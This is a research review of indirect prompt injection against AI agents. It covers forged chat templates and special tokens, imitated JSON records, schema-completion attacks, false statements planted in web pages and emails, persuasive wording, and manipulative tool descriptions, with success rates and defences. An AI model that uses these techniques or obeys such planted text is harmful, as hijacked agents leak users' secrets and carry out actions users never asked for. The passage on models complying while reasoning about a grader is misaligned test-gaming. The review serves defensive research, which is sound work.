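Forged templates also disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3-235B completed 81% of the AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 51% when the tool output contained the plain command, and 28% when the command came in a forged template. Many victims would therefore find their task unfinished, which might alert them to the attack.

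The markup appears to draw the model's attention to the attacker's text. Chang, Jun and Lee measured how two models divided their attention between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Adding role markers to the attacker's text raised its share from 47% to 54% in Qwen-3 and from 49% to 68% in gpt-oss. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, saw a similar shift towards forged turns. Neither result shows that the shift causes the model to comply with the attacker.

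### Closed models and prompt-based defences

The developers of closed models don't publish their chat templates, so an attacker has to guess them. Chang, Jun and Lee tried seven open templates on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen template transferred best, with average success rates of 29.6% on InjecAgent and 23.5% on AgentDojo, compared with 4.4% and 7.6% for plain commands.

The researchers infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. This fits the result on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, where the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 40.1%. But it doesn't explain the highest rate on any closed model, 50.9%, which came from using the template of Google's Gemma on xAI's Grok-3. Perhaps some models treat anything that looks like a message boundary as one. The templates also didn't transfer to every model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in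 AgentDojo, five of the seven did worse than a plain command.

An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can combine several templates in one text. The combined text worked better than the plain command on all three open models tested.

Chang, Jun and Lee also tested three defences that add text to the model's input. The first was a warning to ignore instructions in tool output, including those in chat format. The second put delimiters around the tool output and added an instruction to obey nothing between them. The third repeated the user's request after the tool output. On Qwen-3 and Grok-3, forged templates succeeded more often against these defences than plain commands did against no defence, so the defences did not cancel the markup's advantage, although they may have reduced it.

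### What a real special token adds

ChatInject does not establish whether the models received real special tokens or ordinary characters. Chang, Jun and Lee accessed all their models through a hosted service, and Zhan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot observe how such a service tokenizes text. In one ChatInject test, success on gpt-oss fell from 51.4% to 0.3% when the template's letters were replaced with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The replacement changed both the text and the tokens, so either change could explain the drop.

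To separate the two, Zhan and colleagues ran open models themselves and gave each one the same forged template twice, once with real special tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary fragments. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action. The plain version labelled the roles with ordinary words such as "System".

| Model | Plain role labels | Forged template, ordinary characters | Forged template, real special tokens |
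|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

Splitting a marker also lengthens the input, so Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of length by keeping the special tokens and splitting ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output. This changed the attack's success rate by less than two points, so on three of the four models, most of the attack's success depended on the special tokens. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the sanitised template was less effective than plain labels.

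Qwen3-8B was different because it largely recognised the forged turn from its text, apparently by reasoning about it. Success with ordinary characters fell from 75.3% to 35.8% when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning.

Deng and colleagues reported earlier that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B, where the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues attributed this to the measure, because the call was already almost certain in the selected cases and its probability could hardly fall. When they split the markers the same way in their own cases and counted actual tool calls, the attack's success rate fell by 54 percentage points.

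They attribute the power of special tokens to chat training, where a model sees them only at real message boundaries and learns that they signal a new turn. They also compared three base models, two from Qwen3 and one from Seed-OSS, with their chat-trained versions. In each pair, the chat-trained version had a stronger preference for real special tokens.

*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) also tested a warning in the system message that told open models to treat the user's message as data. The warning's effect varied by model. Where it stopped a plain injection but not a forged turn, sanitising the text to remove the special token stopped the forged turn.

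Sanitising offers limited protection against an attacker who adapts. Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings of the markers that contained no special token, and the best came within 2 to 12 points of the attack success rate without sanitising. Real special tokens also mattered less in the longer AgentDojo tasks, where they added 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on Qwen3-32B.

### Why newer models still fall for imitations

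Edelman and colleagues found that forged chat markers written in ordinary characters still work on much newer models. They compared how often a model carried out a task when the real user asked for it and when the request came in a forged user message inside tool output. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 50% of the real requests and 48% of the forged ones. The rates were 29% and 30% for Claude Opus 5, and 47% and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were more resistant, but still followed forged requests about two-thirds as often as real ones. On simpler tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

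These figures measure impersonation rather than harm, since a model that would refuse a request from its real user can also refuse a forged one. The attacker in these tests could also insert any characters into the tool output, whereas some real tools filter or alter them. Outsiders cannot see how a closed model's provider tokenizes text, so the claim that these models received only ordinary characters depends on the provider having sanitised the text.

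The difference from the weak sanitised attacks on Llama and Seed-OSS may be due to the choice of models and tasks. Edelman and colleagues also combined forged markers with text that sounds like a user, and either could cause a model to misidentify the speaker.

One experiment tested style and forged chat markers separately by asking models whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool. In one version, the text imitated the style of a different role but had no forged markers. In the other, forged markers surrounded random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by the style but often by the markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by the style. This complicates the theory of role confusion, because style is only one of the cues models use.

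Training a model to resist misleading style does little to protect it from forged markers, and the reverse is also true. Edelman and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist each. Both copies learned to resist new examples of the cue they were trained on, but the copy trained on markers gained nothing against misleading style, and the copy trained on style improved slightly against a few kinds of forged marker but not against Qwen's own. Similar training could explain why newer models resist forged reasoning, as Ye and colleagues reported, but still fall for forged markup.

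### Imitated data records

Many tools return structured data, such as JSON or YAML, in which punctuation separates named fields and their values. An email tool, for example, might return a record with a sender, a subject and a body. The email service fills in the sender, but a stranger writes the body. If the body contains text that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, the model may treat the record as two emails, the second from a sender the attacker chose.

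*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on six models. It worked 31% to 43% of the time with imitated JSON and 33% to 100% of the time with imitated web-page structure. Older attacks of this kind on databases had to reproduce the punctuation exactly, because a conventional parser (a program that reads a format by fixed rules) accepts nothing else. Imitations aimed at a language model can be less exact. The models sometimes treated punctuation as a boundary even after the tool had marked it as ordinary text, a standard precaution that stops a parser from making the same mistake.

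Imitated data can mislead an agent without containing a request. In the train example, a rival's comment in a timetable could look like a separate entry in which the first operator cancels the 9:15. The agent would then follow its user's instructions using false data, and defences that look for injected instructions would have nothing to detect. Choi and colleagues report that, against such defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while imitated data succeeded up to 50%.

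The attack also worked on commercial products. In one case, a comment on a software project appeared to come from a maintainer, and coding agents including Claude Code and Codex ran the commands in it. The success rates come from the benchmarks, not these demonstrations.

Real structure can also protect a model. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections succeeded substantially more often in free-form tool output than in the same kind of output formatted as JSON or YAML. Similarly, Zenity Labs found that adding a separate title field to a tool's result could stop an attack on a small model. Both results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, because a clear field boundary may help against a command placed inside the field but fail against text that imitates the boundary.

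### Schema completion and tool calls

Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents* describes attacks that exploit a model's tendency to complete patterns. A model that reads a partly filled record is often most likely to fill in the rest, so an attacker can supply a record whose natural completion is a harmful tool call.

Zenity Labs describes three variants. The model may call a tool with fields that the developer never intended, the value of a legitimate field may continue into another command, or the injected text may give the agent a sequence of steps to carry out. In the main demonstration, the coding tool Cursor, running a Grok model, read an outside software project's README, then encrypted the user's code and sent the decryption key to a remote server.

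This evidence is much weaker than that for ChatInject. Zenity Labs says it measured how often models produced unsafe completions, but it published no rates. It also reported no comparison with the same request in ordinary prose, so the demonstration doesn't show that the structure made the attack work.

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces the steps that turn a completed record into an action. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments as text. The provider's software recognises this text as a tool call and passes it to the agent's software, which parses the arguments and often checks them against the schema. A guard, either a program or a person, can then approve or block the call. Finally, another program puts the values into a command, a file path or a database query and runs it. The same record in an answer to the user would normally just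 be displayed as text.

Strict validation rejects calls with missing fields, values of the wrong type or fields the schema doesn't list. The last check is easy to overlook because JSON Schema, the usual standard, accepts unlisted fields unless the developer forbids them. In one experiment by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, an unlisted field passed the guard and reached a command that the computer ran. Forbidding unlisted fields would also stop the first of Zenity Labs' variants, as long as the schema itself can be trusted.

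Validation does not establish that a permitted value is the right one. The number of the 9:40 is as valid as the number of the 9:15, and a field that accepts any text will accept text containing a command. Validation also helps little when the attacker writes the schema. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz set up a malicious server that copied a legitimate tool's schema and added one field, with a note explaining what to put in it. The model supplied the name of the user's computer in 29 of 30 trials.

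Even a correct check can fail if the guard and the program that runs the call read the same text differently. In one test, an attacker who could alter a call in transit wrote two reservation numbers into it. The guard read the user's number and approved the cancellation, but the program that ran the call read the other number and cancelled another customer's reservation.

An attacker who controls only a web page has to get the model to write such a call, which is harder than the idea of automatic completion suggests. None of the ten models tested put repeated or disguised field names into the call itself. However, the models did copy these names into arguments that contained JSON as text, and in 82 of 84 such calls the guard and the other program read different values. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz parsed each call once, including any JSON inside its arguments, discarded every field outside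 the approved schema, and ran exactly the version that the guard had checked. This stopped all 7,412 of their crafted inputs.

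## Statements and routine requests in place of commands

An attacker can mislead an agent with false data without imitating a record. In the train example, the false notice that the 9:15 has sold out may be enough to make the agent book the 9:40, because the user wants to travel on Friday morning.

### How a statement leads to a tool call

A user who asks an agent to compare trains and book one leaves some rules unstated, such as choosing the next best train if one is full. The agent applies that rule when it reads the notice on the page. It concludes that the 9:15 is unavailable and writes a booking call for the 9:40. It follows no command from the page, and each step would be right if the notice were true.

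Under the instruction hierarchy, the agent should ignore an order on the page, but the hierarchy doesn't help it decide whether a statement there is true. The agent can verify the statement only by checking another source, such as the first operator's page, so a filter that reads only the notice can't verify it.

Some text falls between a statement and an order. A shared document might include a note that reports of a certain kind go to the compliance team before publication. An agent preparing such a report may send it there, because following office procedure is part of the job. An agent may also follow a polite request to add one more figure to a summary, because the request goes so little beyond the user's task that it looks like part of it.

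Researchers disagree about whether a false statement counts as prompt injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) classes it as misinformation, where an agent acts on an unreliable claim without checking it, and reserves indirect prompt injection for embedded instructions. Choi and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly, as any attacker's data that the model mistakes for a different part of its input. Injected instructions are only the best-known kind. The sold-out notice meets neither definition, because the agent correctly reads it as part of a web page and is only wrong to believe it. Prompt injection benchmarks mostly plant instructions, so there is much less data on plain statements.

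A lie also works mostly because of its content. The notice would work just as well if it said that the 9:15 was full. Style matters here if an attacker succeeds more often by phrasing the same content as a statement instead of an order.

### ClawSafety's comparison of orders and statements

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as part of a larger benchmark of agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files, email and command line. The 120 scenarios cover five workplaces: software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations (DevOps). In each workplace, eight attacks arrive through web pages, eight through emails that seem to come from colleagues, and eight through skill files, which the agent treats as operating procedures.

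By default, each test is a 64-turn conversation. The agent spends most of it on ordinary work, encounters the planted text near turn 46, and then writes the reports and email drafts its user requests. An attack succeeds if the agent fully completes the harmful action, such as putting a secret into one of these drafts. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

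On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 40% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61% on Kimi K2.5, 68% on DeepSeek V3 and 75% on GPT-5.1. The 2,520 runs also include Sonnet on two other agent frameworks, where the rates don't quite match the stated design. With 40 cases per channel, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, but the reported rates include 33.3% and 58.3%, which would fit 24 cases.

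These overall rates mix many kinds of attack, so they don't show whether phrasing matters. To examine phrasing, Wei and colleagues picked out three of the eight web attacks on the DevOps workplace. In each, Sonnet read a compliance dashboard with an official-looking alert. Two of the alerts were phrased as commands and the third as a statement.

One imperative alert called for a change to the deployment history. Sonnet compared the alert with four other sources, found that they didn't support it, and left the history unchanged. The other called for a new identifier in the incident log. Sonnet gave five reasons for rejecting the alert and called it a prompt injection attack, but quoted the attacker's identifier in its warning, which Wei and colleagues scored as a partial success for the attack. The declarative alert contained only the claim that a fingerprint identifying the infrastructure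 did not match the live storage system. Sonnet did not check this claim and presented it as a serious problem in a report addressed to a vice president.

Wei and colleagues conclude that imperative phrasing triggers the model's defences and that declarative phrasing bypasses all of them. Three cases on one model can't support such a general rule, and the alerts differed in more than grammar. The two orders asked for changes to stored records, whereas the statement only had to appear in a report the user had requested. The alerts also made different claims, and some may have been easier to disprove than others. Both the agent's own records and a status display on the same page contradicted the deployment alert.

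The benchmark's history is further evidence against the rule. Before settling on their web attacks, Wei and colleagues built twelve versions of a dashboard that displayed wrong figures. These were also statements, and all twelve failed on every leading model tried. The agents compared the figures with local files and trusted the files. A later kind of page instead raised doubts about a correct value by claiming that a bank account was under sanctions review and offering a replacement. Gemini accepted the replacement, but Sonnet did not.

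Similarly, when a single email announced new bank details, the agent found that five local sources disagreed with it and flagged a likely fraud. It accepted the false details only when several files in the workspace agreed with them, a setup that gave the attacker more access than the benchmark's stated limit of one channel. In all these cases, it mattered whether the agent had something reliable to check a claim against. The declarative alert may have worked because nothing in the workspace contradicted it, or because an agent writing an incident report is expected to pass on discrepancies.

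### Familiar senders and office requests

Many of ClawSafety's emails make requests, but word them like a colleague's routine ones. Wei and colleagues tested how much the agent's willingness to comply depended on recognising the sender. They used eight DevOps cases in which the attacker wanted secrets, and planted five fake secrets (test tokens) in each. The default workspace files gave colleagues' names, which matched the senders of the planted emails. A second version kept the same attack text, but its files gave only job titles such as "the incident commander".

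Sonnet leaked all 40 tokens with names but 19 with job titles. Wei and colleagues call this a surface-level change, but a matching name is also evidence of who sent a message, even though an attacker can forge it. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of apparent identity than about the effect of tone. It comes from one model in one workplace, and the 40 tokens belong to only eight cases, so they are not 40 independent trials.

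The sender's role seemed to matter as well. A treasurer's request for data about a payment succeeded, while one from the chief financial officer, who ranks higher, failed. Wei and colleagues infer that the agent's compliance depends on whether the sender would plausibly make the request. But the financial officer's request was also broader and vaguer, which alone could explain the difference.

While building the benchmark, Wei and colleagues observed that requests to add something to a document the agent was already writing succeeded far more often than requests for a new action, which suggests that a request's fit with the task matters. They also observed that rewording requests for secrets in ordinary business language, without computer security terms, took several cases from complete failure to complete success. This suggests that phrasing matters even when the attacker wants the same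 thing. They give no case counts for either observation.

The restructuring email that OpenAI published, described earlier, has both features. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process, so ChatGPT had reason to read a message about staff restructuring closely. The email referred to a meeting the previous Thursday, put the request for an employee's details alongside two harmless tasks about job descriptions and budgets, and presented the outside system as a compliance check.

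The email still contains requests, so it is not an example of a statement replacing a command. It succeeded in 50% of tests, but OpenAI gives neither the number of tests nor a result for the same request without the office setting, so we can't tell how much that setting helped. The rate is also not typical of attacks on ChatGPT, since OpenAI says that most of the secret-extraction attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses.

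### Four ways to phrase an order

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, kept the requested action fixed and changed the wording around it. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had to complete 20 office tasks such as checking a calendar or summarising a report. Each injection came at the end of the first tool's output and named a tool to use and a target, such as an outside email address. An attack succeeded if the target appeared in a tool call, which never happened without an injection.

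The neutral version, a plain note to send the information as well, succeeded in 5 of the 20 tasks (25%). A helpful version, which said that this would make the answer complete, succeeded in 11 (55%). An authority version, which announced a system update that cancelled earlier instructions, succeeded in 12 (60%). A persona version, which told the agent it was now in a special mode for relaying data, succeeded in 15 (75%).

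All four versions are orders, so the experiment tests the effect of the text around a command, not the effect of replacing the command. Rashidi compared each version only with the authority version and reports that no difference reached statistical significance; the closest was with the neutral version (*p* = 0.054). But the largest gap is between the persona and neutral versions (15 successes against 5), for which the same test gives *p* ≈ 0.004. Wording therefore probably did affect this model. Each version had only one template, however, so the result may not extend to other texts of the same kind. It may not extend to other models either. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the authority version, although in 9 of the 20 tasks it called no tools and so never saw the text.

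Rashidi also proposes two framings without testing them. "Contextual" framing would mention what the agent has just read and present the attacker's request as the natural next step. "Technical" framing would put the instruction into structured data. Rashidi suggests that contextual framing could be more effective than any of the four tested framings.

That suggestion comes from the results with the authority wording. Five tasks resisted the attack wherever its text appeared in the sequence of tool outputs. In one of them, the user wanted a thank-you email for the team and the attacker wanted a secret copy. But an attack worked when the user wanted a summary of a financial report and the attacker, posing as a regulator, wanted the report forwarded. Rashidi attributes the difference to semantic distance, which is how far the attacker's requested action is from the user's task, and warns that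 it may distort comparisons between kinds of task.

The explanation came after the results, and the resistant tasks also tended to involve riskier actions such as deleting data. Distance did not fully determine the outcome either. The paper says that the five tasks resisted every wording, but its counts contradict this. Two of the five were among the four deletion tasks, and the helpful and persona versions each succeeded on three of those four, so each version must have succeeded on at least one of the two.

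### Requests that leave the user's task intact

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company called Revenant Systems, argues that the size of the request matters far more than its tone. After reading the work on role confusion, he tested 42 models with just over 5,000 injection attempts and posted the results on the forum LessWrong.

In the main test of wording, the user asked about the weather, and the tool's output contained a planted request for a meaningless string. Some requests asked the model to include the string in its answer, which it could do while still reporting the weather. Others asked for the string and nothing else, so the model could comply only by ignoring the user's question. In another test, the model was a customer-support agent with a tool for issuing refunds and a policy on when to use it. Text in a support ticket asked for a $500 refund, and the test tried three wordings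 of this request.

| Test | Wording | Requested action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Calm | Add the string to the answer | 85 of 96 (88.5%) |
| String | Calm | Replace the answer with the string | 33 of 96 (34.4%) |
| String | Forceful | Replace the answer with the string | 37 of 96 (38.5%) |
| Refund | Polite aside | Issue the refund | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |
| Refund | Calm system note | Issue the refund | 24 of 48 (50.0%) |
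| Refund | Override of the refund policy | Issue the refund | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

A calm request succeeded less often when it replaced the user's task than when it added to it, by 54 percentage points. Making the replacement request forceful raised its success by about four points. Fisher concludes that models will follow a stranger's instruction if they can also complete the user's task.

The 54-point gap is too large to be chance, but these figures don't cover all 42 models. Fisher ran six trials per model for each wording, so 96 trials correspond to 16 models. With samples of this size, the four-point difference in tone has a 95% interval from about −9 to +18 points, so a moderate effect is still possible.

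The wording also differed. The calm replacement contained an instruction to ignore the original question, much like the stock phrases of older attacks, while the addition contained only an instruction to include the string. Some of the gap could come from models recognising that stock phrase. The string was also harmless, which gave models little reason to refuse to add it, so the 88.5% success rate doesn't mean that a request to leak a password would succeed as often.

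Some models may also have realised they were being tested. Qwen3.5 identified the text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials but often complied anyway, and its reasoning was about what the grader wanted. Fisher acknowledges that this makes such figures unreliable. He also found four scoring and design errors that affected key results, and corrected them by rescoring the saved responses. He has published his data, but the study has not been peer reviewed and nobody appears to have repeated it.

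The refund test is closer to a real attack, and its success rate ranged from 2% to 50% depending on the wording, even though all three versions asked for the same refund. Fisher suggests that the override did worse than the calm note because its wording made the policy violation explicit. That doesn't explain why the polite aside did worst. The calm version was a system note, so it may have had authority that the aside lacked, as the theory of role confusion would predict. The differences in success contradict any broad claim that only the size of the request matters.

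Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, provide independent evidence that fit matters. They call an attack near-target if its intended outcome resembles a correct answer. If the user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, a near-target attack might tell the model to change the time to 11 a.m., while a distant one might tell it to print only the word "HACKED".

The experiments tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks, such as question answering, and on two agent benchmarks. Each attack method had three attempts per task and succeeded if at least one worked. Errors that the model also made without an attack did not count. In both settings, near-target attacks succeeded more often than attacks with fixed, unrelated goals on every model. On the language tasks, their success rates were 9 to 36 percentage points higher when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer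 and 2 to 17 points higher when the attacker wanted a harmful one. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of the fixed attacks but 36.7% of those seeking a slightly wrong answer.

This is stronger evidence than Fisher's tests because it covers many tasks and outcomes that would matter to a user. It still doesn't isolate the effect of fit, because a language model wrote each near-target goal together with the instruction meant to achieve it, so the wording was tailored to the task as well. That model also had a correct answer to work from, which a real attacker might not have. Every attack contained an instruction, so the study doesn't test bare statements.

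Chang and colleagues also treat the user's task as central. They describe how attacks differ along nine dimensions, none of which is tone. Three of them compare the attack with the task: whether it stays on the same topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it lets the agent finish the job. The other six include the source of the text, whether people can see it, and whether it takes effect only under a condition.

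This doesn't show that tone is unimportant, since they chose dimensions that affect which defences apply. Their rewritten AgentDojo attacks, described earlier, succeeded more often than the originals. But each rewrite stayed close to the user's topic and had two other properties, and any of the three could have helped.

Chang and colleagues describe six publicly documented attacks and class three as designed to disrupt the user's task. This contradicts Fisher's claim that no real attacker tells a model to stop answering, which is his reason for calling additions the dangerous kind. The six were chosen for variety, so they show that such attacks exist but not how common they are. One of the other three attacks fit closely with the user's task. A user asked an agent to deal with a reported problem in a public software project, and the report led the agent to copy information from private projects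 into its proposed fix.

### Whether phrasing or fit explains success

These studies involve different kinds of fit. Fisher's string had nothing to do with the weather, but the model could add it without neglecting the user. Gong and colleagues asked for outcomes that resembled the right answer, even when this ruined the user's task. For Wei and colleagues and for Rashidi, a fitting action looks like a natural part of the work. An attack can fit in one of these ways and not in another, so the studies better support several related claims than one general law.

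Their results still agree often enough that fit probably explains much of the difference between attacks, but it can't explain all of it. In Fisher's refund test and Rashidi's experiment, success varied widely when the wording changed but the requested action stayed the same. The template experiment by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, gave a similar result with an identical command. Fit may affect whether a model treats a request as reasonable, and phrasing affects whose request it appears to be.

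Requests far from the user's task are often also more harmful, such as deleting a database or sending passwords to a stranger, so it is hard to tell why a model doesn't carry them out. In ClawSafety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, even though it leaked secrets in documents the user had requested. It may have avoided those actions because they didn't fit the task, or because it was trained against obviously dangerous actions.

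Wording can also make a request seem to fit the user's task. In OpenAI's example, sending an employee's address to an unknown system has little to do with researching a process, but it starts to look relevant when the email calls it a compliance check. A study that counts this request as a good fit would overlook the role of the phrasing.

With a bare statement, the two can't be fully separated even in principle, because a statement leads to an action only through the user's task. A false notice about the 9:15 does nothing to an agent that is translating a poem, but that agent could still follow an order to send an email. A fair test would therefore use tasks where the statement matters. Researchers could give an agent the train task with two versions of the page, one with a false notice that the 9:15 has sold out and one with the same notice plus an order to book the 9:40. They could run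 both versions with and without access to the first operator's page, to see how much depends on checking. A large gap between the two versions across many tasks and models would support the rule that Wei and colleagues drew from three alerts.

The large competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) can't settle the question either, because its organisers made every harmful action relevant to what the agent was already doing. They left it to future work to vary how relevant the action is.

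## Wording and formatting that sway which tool or option is chosen

The rival can also get the booking without putting a false notice on its page. If the page only praises the 9:40 as the traveller's trusted choice, the agent may still book that train, even though the praise is neither an instruction nor a checkable fact. Praise can also sway the agent before it opens any page, because a model chooses between tools based on text written by the tools' makers.

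### How a model chooses a tool

The model receives each tool's name, description and parameters (the details a call must contain). It compares the names and descriptions with the user's request and writes a call to the tool that seems to fit best. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, uses the same process. The developer who publishes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, writes the names and descriptions.

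The model usually has no evidence of how well a tool works, such as how often it has failed or what other users thought of it. If two timetable tools take the same parameters and do the same job, the model can only choose between them based on their wording and irrelevant cues such as which one comes first.

### Editing one of two identical tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), measured how much a tool's description alone affects whether a model uses it. They took standard benchmark test cases in which the user's request needs a single tool, gave the model two copies of that tool, and edited the description of one copy. A copy counted as used if the model called it with correct arguments at least once and never with incorrect ones, so both copies could count as used in the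 same test.

Models did not use two copies of a tool equally even when the descriptions were the same. GPT-4.1 used the copy listed first in 80.2% of tests and the other in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 76.7% and never used the other. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every test in both orders, totaling 516 tests per edit on these two models. They later ran a larger set of tests on ten models.

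The table shows how much more often the models used the edited copy than the original. The last column gives the average usage of each copy across the ten models.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten models (edited vs original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive sentence | 7.48:1 | 7.84:1 | 81.8% vs 7.3% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28:1 | 1.76:1 | 61.8% vs 30.5% |
| Usage example | 1.13:1 | 1.60:1 | 53.2% vs 31.5% |
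| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.31:1 | 1.06:1 | 55.1% vs 39.4% |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.29:1 | 1.01:1 | 51.8% vs 43.6% |
| Longer description | 1.32:1 | 1.01:1 | 48.1% vs 39.0% |
| Professional tone | 1.11:1 | 0.98:1 | 46.6% vs 44.0% |
| Casual tone | 1.09:1 | 0.95:1 | 46.5% vs 43.9% |
| Several edits combined | 12.19:1 | 11.22:1 | 56.3% vs 18.3% |

The assertive sentence was a claim that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose and should be called whenever possible. Adding it largely overcame the effect of order. Qwen used the original copy in an average of 8.5% of tests across the two orders, so its usage can't have exceeded 17% even when it came first.

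The part about calling the tool whenever possible is close to a command, though advice on when to use a tool normally belongs in its description. Faghih and colleagues also tested each part separately. The claim of effectiveness alone produced ratios of 4.41:1 on GPT-4.1 and 3.19:1 on Qwen, compared with 3.02:1 and 1.96:1 for the advice alone. The claim had the larger effect on both models, but the two parts differ in content as well as grammar, so this doesn't show whether statements generally work better than commands.

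A description's claims affected usage much more than its tone did. Rewriting it in a professional or casual voice changed usage by about a tenth at most, while a short claim about maintenance more than quadrupled usage on GPT-4.1. Which claims increased usage also varied by model. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, used the copy that claimed to be trusted by OpenAI in 76.0% of tests and the original in 8.8%. With the assertive sentence, it never used the original correctly. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such biases, but one model is little evidence.

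Combining edits did not always help. The combined description did best on GPT-4.1 and Qwen, but across the ten models its advantage over the original was about 3:1, compared with about 11:1 for the assertive sentence alone. On o4-mini it won by only 45.4% to 37.8%. The combined text was longer and contained several boasts, which may have weakened the effect of the assertive sentence or made the model discount the description, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

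### From a ratio to a share of the market

A ratio of 7:1 between two tools gives the edited one 7/8 of the usage, or 87.5%. A real agent may have more tools to choose from. If the edited tool has weight *w* and each of *n* unedited rivals has weight 1, its share is

*w* / (*w* + *n*)

If the edited tool has a weight of 7 and each of its nine rivals has a weight of 1, the model chooses the edited tool 7/16 of the time, or 44%, compared with 10% if all ten tools were equal. This assumes that the model remains seven times as likely to choose the edited tool as any one rival, however many rivals there are.

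GPT-4.1 sometimes used both copies, so its starting ratio is not exactly a split between them. It used the edited copy in 78.3% of tests, the original in 10.5%, and at least one of them in 78.9%. It must therefore have used both in about 10% of tests and the original alone in less than 1%. If it had been allowed only one call, it might have almost always chosen the edited copy over the original.

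*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on the assumption. The researchers had models choose among five real tools for the same job, after adding a fixed promotional text to one of them. The text contained the assertive sentence and the claims about maintenance, OpenAI's trust and 100,000 users. A tool with a weight of 7 against four rivals should be chosen 7/11 of the time, or 64%. The six models chose the promoted tool 65% of the time on average.

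That close agreement is partly luck, because individual models' shares ranged from 38% for Llama 3.1 (a weight of about 2.5) to 89% for Grok 3 Mini (about 34). The promotional text was also longer than the assertive sentence, and the five tools were not identical. The 44% figure is a reasonable guess for a typical model of that period, but it predicts individual models poorly.

The calculation also assumes that the rivals leave their descriptions alone. If all ten added the same sentence, each would be back at 10%. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models choose among eight servers that tell the time, six with promotional names or descriptions and two with plain ones. If promotional wording had a fixed weight in the models' choices, one of the promoted servers should have won, as they usually had against plain rivals. Three of the models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and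 Gemini 2.5) chose a plain server every time, and their replies gave a preference for the most straightforward tool as the reason. The test was small and covered only one kind of server, but it suggests that promotional wording becomes less effective, or even backfires, when most competitors use it.

### Automated rewriting

An attacker can automate the search for wording that works. In ToolTweak, a language model proposes a new name and description for the attacker's tool, and the software counts how often an agent picks the tool across 100 user requests. The model then receives the result and tries again, for ten rounds in total. It can change only the name and description, and it is instructed to keep the text plausible. Sneh and colleagues compare the process to A/B testing, in which companies test versions of a web page and keep the one that sells best.

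Across ten kinds of task, each with five competing tools, the average selection rate rose from about 20% to between 34% (Llama 3.1) and 82% (DeepSeek). These figures are for the best version found in each search, so they may be a few points too high. Much of the gain came in the first two rounds. An attacker who could see neither the users' requests nor the competing tools still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who could see both.

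Yet the fixed promotional text, which needed no search, did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. ToolTweak's automatically rewritten text was harder to neutralise, however. When the agent paraphrased every description in objective language before choosing a tool, the fixed text's selection rates fell to between 20% and 38%, while ToolTweak's best versions were still chosen 27% to 63% of the time. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from tool names, which can influence the choice and were not paraphrased.

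Wang and colleagues compared several advertising styles on MCP servers. Each promoted server competed with five others that had the same name and function. When its description began by calling it the best tool in the world, the models chose it almost every time. The researchers then had GPT-4o write subtler descriptions in four styles and repeatedly revise them to look less suspicious. The authoritative style, which implies expert approval, won 82% of choices on average across the five models. The emotional and exaggerated styles each won about 54%.

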